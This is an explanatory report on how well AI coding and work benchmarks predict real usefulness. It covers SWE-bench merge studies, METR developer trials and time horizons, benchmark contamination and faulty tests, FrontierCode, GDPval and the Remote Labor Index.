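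Maintainers rejected some changes for style and others because they broke other parts of the project or did not fix the reported problem, even though every test had passed. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more changes that maintainers would merge than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but many more of its unmergeable changes passed the tests and fell short because of poor code. Its test scores therefore improved much more than its rate of mergeable changes.

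For a buyer, the order of the models matters more than the size of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing changes, the tests would still rank the models correctly. METR's data suggest that they don't always. When METR ranked five models by the length of task they could complete half the time, GPT-5 came second if success meant passing the tests, but tied for last if it meant being accepted by maintainers. Those estimates are rough, because SWE-bench problems don't vary much in length, but they fit METR's finding that GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models at code quality.

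The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one or two maintainers reviewed each project, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from the code and how much from the reviewers. METR had weaker evidence that the acceptance rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

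METR concludes that anyone who took a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified to mean that a model could resolve 60% of a project's issues would have been badly wrong. It does not conclude that these models were unable to write acceptable code. Clearer instructions or one round of comments might have fixed many of the faults, and newer models may make fewer of them.

### Programmers with and without AI

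A maintainer's decision about a change doesn't measure how much it helps the programmer. A change can save hours of work even if it needs ten minutes of repair, or waste an afternoon even if it looks nearly right. METR measured the effect on programmers more directly in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

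The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. The later merge study makes it somewhat less surprising. If maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass the tests, a developer who uses AI has to find and fix the problems in those changes.

The 19% figure describes tools from the first half of 2025, and METR has since tried to update it. It began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results as changes in the time a task took:

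| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, although neither rules out a small loss. METR considers them unreliable, and probably too low, because the popularity of AI tools interfered with the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

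Suppose AI halves the time needed for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves a sixth of the developer's time. But the trial will find no saving if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Employers have much the same problem when they try to learn how well a test predicts performance by studying only the people they hired.

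METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the study, so the real bias should be smaller than in this example. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Developers who left an agent running while they worked on something else struggled to say how long either task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

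*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to estimate roughly how much the missing tasks might have changed the result. Reweighting the results with assumptions that deliberately favour AI gives a saving of about 20%, compared with about 6% for the trial as a whole, but the 20% is not presented as a best guess.

METR has since added a survey, which it calls "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence (METR, 2026). The survey asks about the value of what people produce as well as their speed, since someone with an AI agent may take on work they would otherwise have skipped. But people answer such questions badly, as the developers in the first trial did when they wrongly predicted that AI would speed them up.

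Between the two trials, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 50% to about 80%, and AI tools probably became more useful to these developers. We would expect this if the score has predictive validity. But many other things about the tools changed over the same months, including how people used them, and neither trial compared models with different scores. A manager therefore can't use the trials to estimate how much another ten points on the benchmark would help developers.

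### How the score lost its links

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Over the previous six months the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the issue didn't mention, so a model that fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something outside the issue. One of these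 problems came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that had fixed three issues. The benchmark gave models the text of only one issue but tested them on all three.

In a later audit, OpenAI found that such faults arose because the people who wrote the tests wanted to check one specific change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the rate between 5% and 10%, and now marks the benchmark "Flawed". If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models had almost reached that score, so further gains would increasingly have to come from problems that a model could solve only by guessing or already knowing the answer.

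Some models had already learned some of the answers in training. The issues, fixes and tests are all public, and AI developers train their models on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a new setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score improved over those six months.

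OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem to see how common this was. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised any model's score, because a model can remember a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI did not estimate what each model would have scored without the exposure, and its examples are the clearest ones it found. It also had a commercial reason to downplay the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. However, OpenAI also found contamination in its own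 model, which makes the finding easier to trust.

The audit also affects METR's merge study. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests, after a small check in which the tests wrongly rejected a good change for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's results suggest that such errors are more common on the hard problems, so the 24-point gap may be somewhat overstated. But maintainers also refused about half of the changes that passed, and that result doesn't depend on the assumption.

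People often describe this kind of decline with Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s about what happens when a central bank tries to steer the economy by a statistic. In its usual form, the law is that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. If a company keeps whichever training methods raise its model's score, it will keep some that make the model better at programming and some that only make it better at this benchmark, even if nobody means to cheat.

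A score can become a weaker indicator of programming ability while its operational meaning stays the same. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its programming ability and an unrelated advantage on this particular test. The correlation between score and ability is then the square root of ability's share of the variance in scores. If ability has a variance of 4 across models and the advantage has a variance of 1, the correlation is √(4/5), or 0.89. Suppose the leading models later become similar in ability but differ more in how much of the benchmark was in their training data. If the variance in ability falls to 1 and the variance in the advantage rises to 3, the correlation drops to √(1/4), or 0.50.

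Contamination can distort SWE-bench scores even when no one is trying to raise them. AI companies would train on Django's code even if SWE-bench didn't exist, because their customers use Django. Faulty tests make the distortion worse. As long as a capable model can solve every problem without having seen the answer, memorization gives other models only a limited advantage. But once the only unsolved problems are those whose tests check requirements missing from the problem description, a model that has memorized those requirements will outscore one that is better at programming but hasn't.

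The relation between SWE-bench scores and usable software changes seems to have weakened, so a study that validated SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would be little help in interpreting a score from 2026. With intelligence tests and job performance, by contrast, psychologists mostly corrected their estimate of a relation that had been there all along.

### Writing the merge decision into the test

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote a list of criteria for each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,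 its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets, including optional ones such as readability.

Some criteria are ordinary tests, but the graders also check for problems that SWE-bench misses. They run the model's own tests on the old code to confirm that those tests fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't show that the bug was fixed. They also check that the change leaves unrelated files alone. One language model reviews style, and another adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation.

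The blockers can be strict. One task requires the model to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines would still go to the error output. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the change. No test of the program's current behaviour would have detected the problem, because the user sees the same text either way.

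Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding a second copy of a bug when the user has reported only one. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2's 49.1% is its average mark across all tasks, counting zero for any solution that failed a blocker, and shouldn't be read as the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. A model that cleared the blockers on 60% of tasks and earned 82% of the marks on those would score about 49%. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, Fable 5.2 must have cleared the blockers on at least 49.1% of tasks, and probably on more.

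It is harder to say whether the stricter definition predicts anything better. Four models have published scores on both an early version of FrontierCode and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, still relies on tests alone. The FrontierCode figures in the table are for its 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues reported three of these figures, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the one for Fable 5 and the SWE-bench Pro scores.

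| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The four models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, so a buyer choosing among them would have learned nothing new from FrontierCode about which was best. But models that differ this much are easy to rank. When Cognition compared eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0, the top two kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.83. The range of scores also widened from 11 points to 28. Cognition presents this as an improvement, but it is one only if the wider gaps reflect differences that users would notice.

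Cognition has partly built the outcome, whether a change is mergeable, into its FrontierCode benchmark. If "mergeable" only means that a change meets the criteria, FrontierCode measures it by definition. But Lu and colleagues also claim that a project would approve any change that meets its maintainer's criteria. That could be false, because the maintainer writes the criteria beforehand and software applies them, so no maintainer decides whether to approve the model's change.

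METR's method would test the claim well. Maintainers who had not written the criteria would review a mix of passing and failing changes without knowing which were which. There are two reasons to expect only moderate agreement between the criteria and the maintainers' decisions. First, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's criteria can't perfectly predict another's decision. Second, FrontierCode's standard differs slightly from the one that projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had found a subtle fault in the original. In one case the merged code contained a security hole. Correcting such faults may make a benchmark better at measuring code quality but less accurate at predicting what maintainers accept.

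Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Its claim that FrontierCode wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro comes from its own analysis. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page marks the benchmark "Not enough info". Keeping tasks private protects against memorised answers better than against Goodhart's law, because a company can still train a model to score well with the kind of grader FrontierCode uses.

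Even a perfect forecast of merge decisions would leave out the time maintainers spend reviewing the changes they reject. If a project gets ten AI-written changes a day and can merge half of them, its maintainers still have to review all ten.

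## Task-completion time horizons

SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative once the best models had solved nearly every problem that had a fair test. METR designed a measure with no maximum score, the time horizon, which should stay informative for longer. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) published the first estimates, and its chart became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

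### How METR calculates a horizon

The original suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and a program scores each one. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies, with the aim of making it run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

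METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks, and its researchers estimated the times for 21 others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This averages the logarithms of the times, so attempts of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, where an ordinary average would give 75. Each model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

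p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the slope. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the chance is about 80% on a 12-minute task and about 23% on a 240-minute one.

The slope also determines how much shorter the horizon becomes when a user needs a success rate above 50%. For 80% success, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). With a slope of 0.86, that is one fifth of h, and Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. On the same curve, a user who needed 95% success could give this model only tasks of up to two minutes. METR had too few tasks to measure 95% reliability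 with confidence.

### What the number doesn't mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's creators, starts from the statement that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Many people would misread this as meaning that the model can work unaided for nearly five hours. METR doesn't count the time the model takes, which could be ten minutes or ten hours, so a model that runs all night may still have a short horizon.

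A 50% horizon of one hour mostly means that the model can reliably do some one-hour tasks and can't do others, not that it has an even chance on each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, the model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. The usual version of the curve, which assumes that attempts are independent, would predict about 60%. Running a model again on a task it has failed therefore often won't help.

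Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success would then halve with every additional h minutes, where h is its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% chance of success at 19 minutes and a 6% chance at 240. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR estimates the ratio at between a quarter and a sixth. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length may explain the difference, because it would make the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

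### The trend over release dates

Few capability labels are as regularly related to another variable as time horizon is to release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months over those six years (207 days, 95% interval 166 to 240). The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days, so the choice of a 50% success rate affects the level of the trend line but hardly its slope. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so the method doesn't force the points into a line.

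The trend has since become steeper. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. Much of that difference came from the change in tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they double every seven months.

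Forecasters have used the trend to predict later scores with fair success. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is far closer to the January forecast, but METR measured it on different tasks, so we can't tell from it which guess was better.

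Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They traced part of the difference to SWE-bench's human times, which were annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. These estimates were especially low for the easiest problems, which made the older, weaker models look worse than they were and exaggerated the growth.

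### Whether equal jumps mean the same thing

Nguyen and Fithian found that a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. They estimated how hard each task was for AI models and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the three-minute tasks can also do many of the half-hour ones. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they used, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

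Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a unitless ability score for each model. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR may therefore have been measuring general ability at its tasks and roughly converting it into minutes. Its ranking of the models may be sound even if that conversion is not.

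This matters for extending the chart into the future, because nobody knows how human time relates to difficulty for tasks that take days or weeks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation could become flat or steep again for such tasks. If it became flat, a modest improvement in the models would lengthen horizons sharply.

### Choosing the human clock

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were about what the contractors' times predicted, and lower than the maintainers' times predicted. By these ratios, a job that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. A manager who reads a one-hour time horizon as an hour of an experienced employee's work will expect far too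 much of the model.

The recorded times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks in the newer suite, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Its timings for the other tasks exclude people who gave up or got the answer wrong. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the horizons with these problems in mind. Accounting for failed human attempts implied that the tasks were longer than recorded, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

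The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. METR has similarly said since 2025 that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models together, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

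An error that varies with the length of the task is more serious, as the SWE-bench comparison showed. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which only METR has the data to check. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

### Untidy work and other fields

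Nearly all of METR's tasks involve computers, come with complete instructions and have an answer that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues list what this leaves out, including other people, limited resources and situations that change during the work. They scored their longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR therefore responds to the criticism that its tasks are too neat by arguing that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth. This evidence covers only the modest messiness found in tasks that a program can score, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be slower on the full range of a software engineer's work.

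In some fields, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found this when it tried to apply the measure to questions about videos, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Ord notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, and that AI can almost instantly do some jobs that take people a very long time. When human time predicts success poorly, the slope b is close to zero and the horizon loses its practical meaning. With a slope of 0.2, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of under four seconds.

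The fast growth may also be mainly in software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in those two areas. Developers can check answers in these areas automatically, so they can train models by rewarding correct ones. This is harder for work whose quality takes judgement or years to establish.

METR responded to this criticism in its November update by adding open-ended tasks from AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on such tasks. These results don't convert into hours, so the 27-hour figure covers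 only the checkable tasks.

### The newest models

The label is least precise for the models that people most want to know about. METR can locate the 50% point well only if its suite contains plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and the best models soon ran out of tasks they couldn't do. *Time Horizon 1.1* more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of them. Three of its estimates show how the uncertainty grew:

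| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The interval around its time horizon is so wide that the model could have been no better than Opus 4.5 or more than ten times better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the suite was nearly exhausted, and METR added its last model to the original chart in May. The November suite can measure somewhat longer horizons, but it introduces a break in the series.

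The software that runs the model makes a smaller difference. When METR moved to a new testing system in January, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old system to 6.0 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are well within the margins of error, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old system. To get the same horizon for a model, two teams would have to use the same software as well as the same tasks.

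### Forecasting scores and forecasting work saved

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in nine or ten months. This forecast is about METR's tasks, but many people who share the chart draw a broader conclusion. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the message of their posts is that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues were more careful, predicting that AI would automate month-long software tasks only if their results carried over to real work.

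In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided the first substantial data on real work, covering how coding agents perform for the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That puts the 50% horizon for this work at around two hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

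The gap widens at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart, and finds the forecasts up to 133 times too high for OpenAI and 177 times too high for Google. His figures imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The largest ratios overstate METR's error because they use an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is about what METR measured at 50%. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% one, METR's November result implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, which is still 22 to 34 times OpenAI's figure.

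Much of the remaining difference could come from whose completion times are used to measure task length. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, they resemble the maintainers' times in METR's experiment. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes might take a contractor between 1 and 3.6 hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests at work may be impossible for anyone. But a research manager can assign work to insiders, so the shorter horizon is the useful one for that manager. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which a fixed difference between insiders and contractors can't explain.

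An agent that can complete a task may still not save time, because a person has to explain the task, check the result, and do the task by hand if the agent fails. The average saving is the chance of success multiplied by the task's length, minus the time spent explaining and checking. The table shows this saving for the model with a 60-minute horizon, first assuming that explaining and checking take a fixed 10 minutes, then assuming that they take a quarter of the time the task takes by hand.

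| Time by hand | Chance of success | Saving, fixed 10 minutes | Saving, a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | none | 7 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 23% | 46 minutes | 4 minutes lost |

An agent is most useful on tasks well beyond its horizon if people can check its work quickly, but it wastes time on those tasks if checking takes longer as tasks get longer. METR's suite can't show which is true of a given job, because a program checks the work in the suite. METR's developer trials found a slowdown at first and a probable time saving later, while the best horizon rose about fivefold during 2025, but two results aren't enough to estimate how many hours are saved as horizons grow.

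More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. This suggests that AI was saving Anthropic's researchers a great deal of work. But the rate of progress comes from Epoch AI's general capability index, which is itself based on benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was ambiguous.

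## Two measures of paid professional work

METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score. Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025 cover a wider range of paid work and have people judge the results. OpenAI made GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, made the Remote Labor Index. Both teams say they measure economically valuable work, but their first results differed widely. The best model did at least as well as a professional in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

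### Tasks from 44 occupations

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. To identify these, they used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

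Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished work and often some reference files. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and then prepare a quote in Excel from a price list.

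Another professional from the same occupation then reads the request and ranks the competing deliverables without being told who or what made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable habits and Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the 47.6%, which counts ties in the model's favour. A model exactly as good as the professionals would therefore score more than 50%. For example, if a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would win half of the rest and score 60%.

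### Projects from the freelance market

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and paid an average of $41 for each past project. After a long review, they had 240 projects, including some from other sources. Each consists of a brief, any files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

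The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects raise the averages.

Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. No actual client takes part. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

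Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly every deliverable failed. Two people who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed six projects worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, evaluators found 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted, and some had more than one of these problems. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

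### Scores since the launch

By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of its GDPval comparisons and tying 14%. Graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the index, which was still only about 4%.

Scores on the index have risen faster since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better test conditions explain part of the rise from 2.5%. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50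 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

The late-2026 GDPval standings come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. An AI judge compares models only with one another, so the resulting Elo ratings, a relative scale borrowed from chess, can't show how often a model would beat a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A model with a ten-point lead would win about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically level.

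### Why the scores are so far apart

The launch results came from different systems, but the gap is just as wide when the same model is tested on both measures. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the index's projects. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons and completed 2.5% of the projects.

One possible mechanism is that a project needs several things to go right, though nobody has established that this is the cause. If a project has five independent parts and the agent does each one acceptably 48% of the time, all five will be acceptable 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, of the time. That matches the launch results, but the later scores are evidence against this mechanism. With GPT-5.2's 71%, five parts would give a success rate of 18%, and a project would need about eleven parts for the rate to fall to the actual 2.5%.

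The most obvious difference is length, since the average index project takes four times as long as the average GDPval task. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But within the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, which is also why METR's time-horizon method fits these projects badly. The two sets also overlap in length, since a quarter of the public GDPval tasks take ten hours or more and half of the index's projects take less than twelve. Length alone therefore can't explain the gap.

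The amount of context explains even less, because both benchmarks supply everything the model needs. GPT-5 did do worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files. That is a reason to expect models to do worse at work, where people seldom write instructions as complete as the originals, but it applies to both benchmarks.

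A better explanation is the kind of work the model has to produce. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and most of its deliverables are ordinary office documents. The index leans towards 3D models, video, architecture and design, partly because evaluators had to be able to view the work in a web browser. That requirement excluded back-end programming, for example, which suits AI much better. The few projects that agents completed at launch were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct visual work. The tools may have made this worse, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that some agents used, so those agents had to use weaker substitutes.

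File format alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had win rates of 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, well above its rate on plain text. The article suggests that neat layout may have swayed the graders even where the content was no better.

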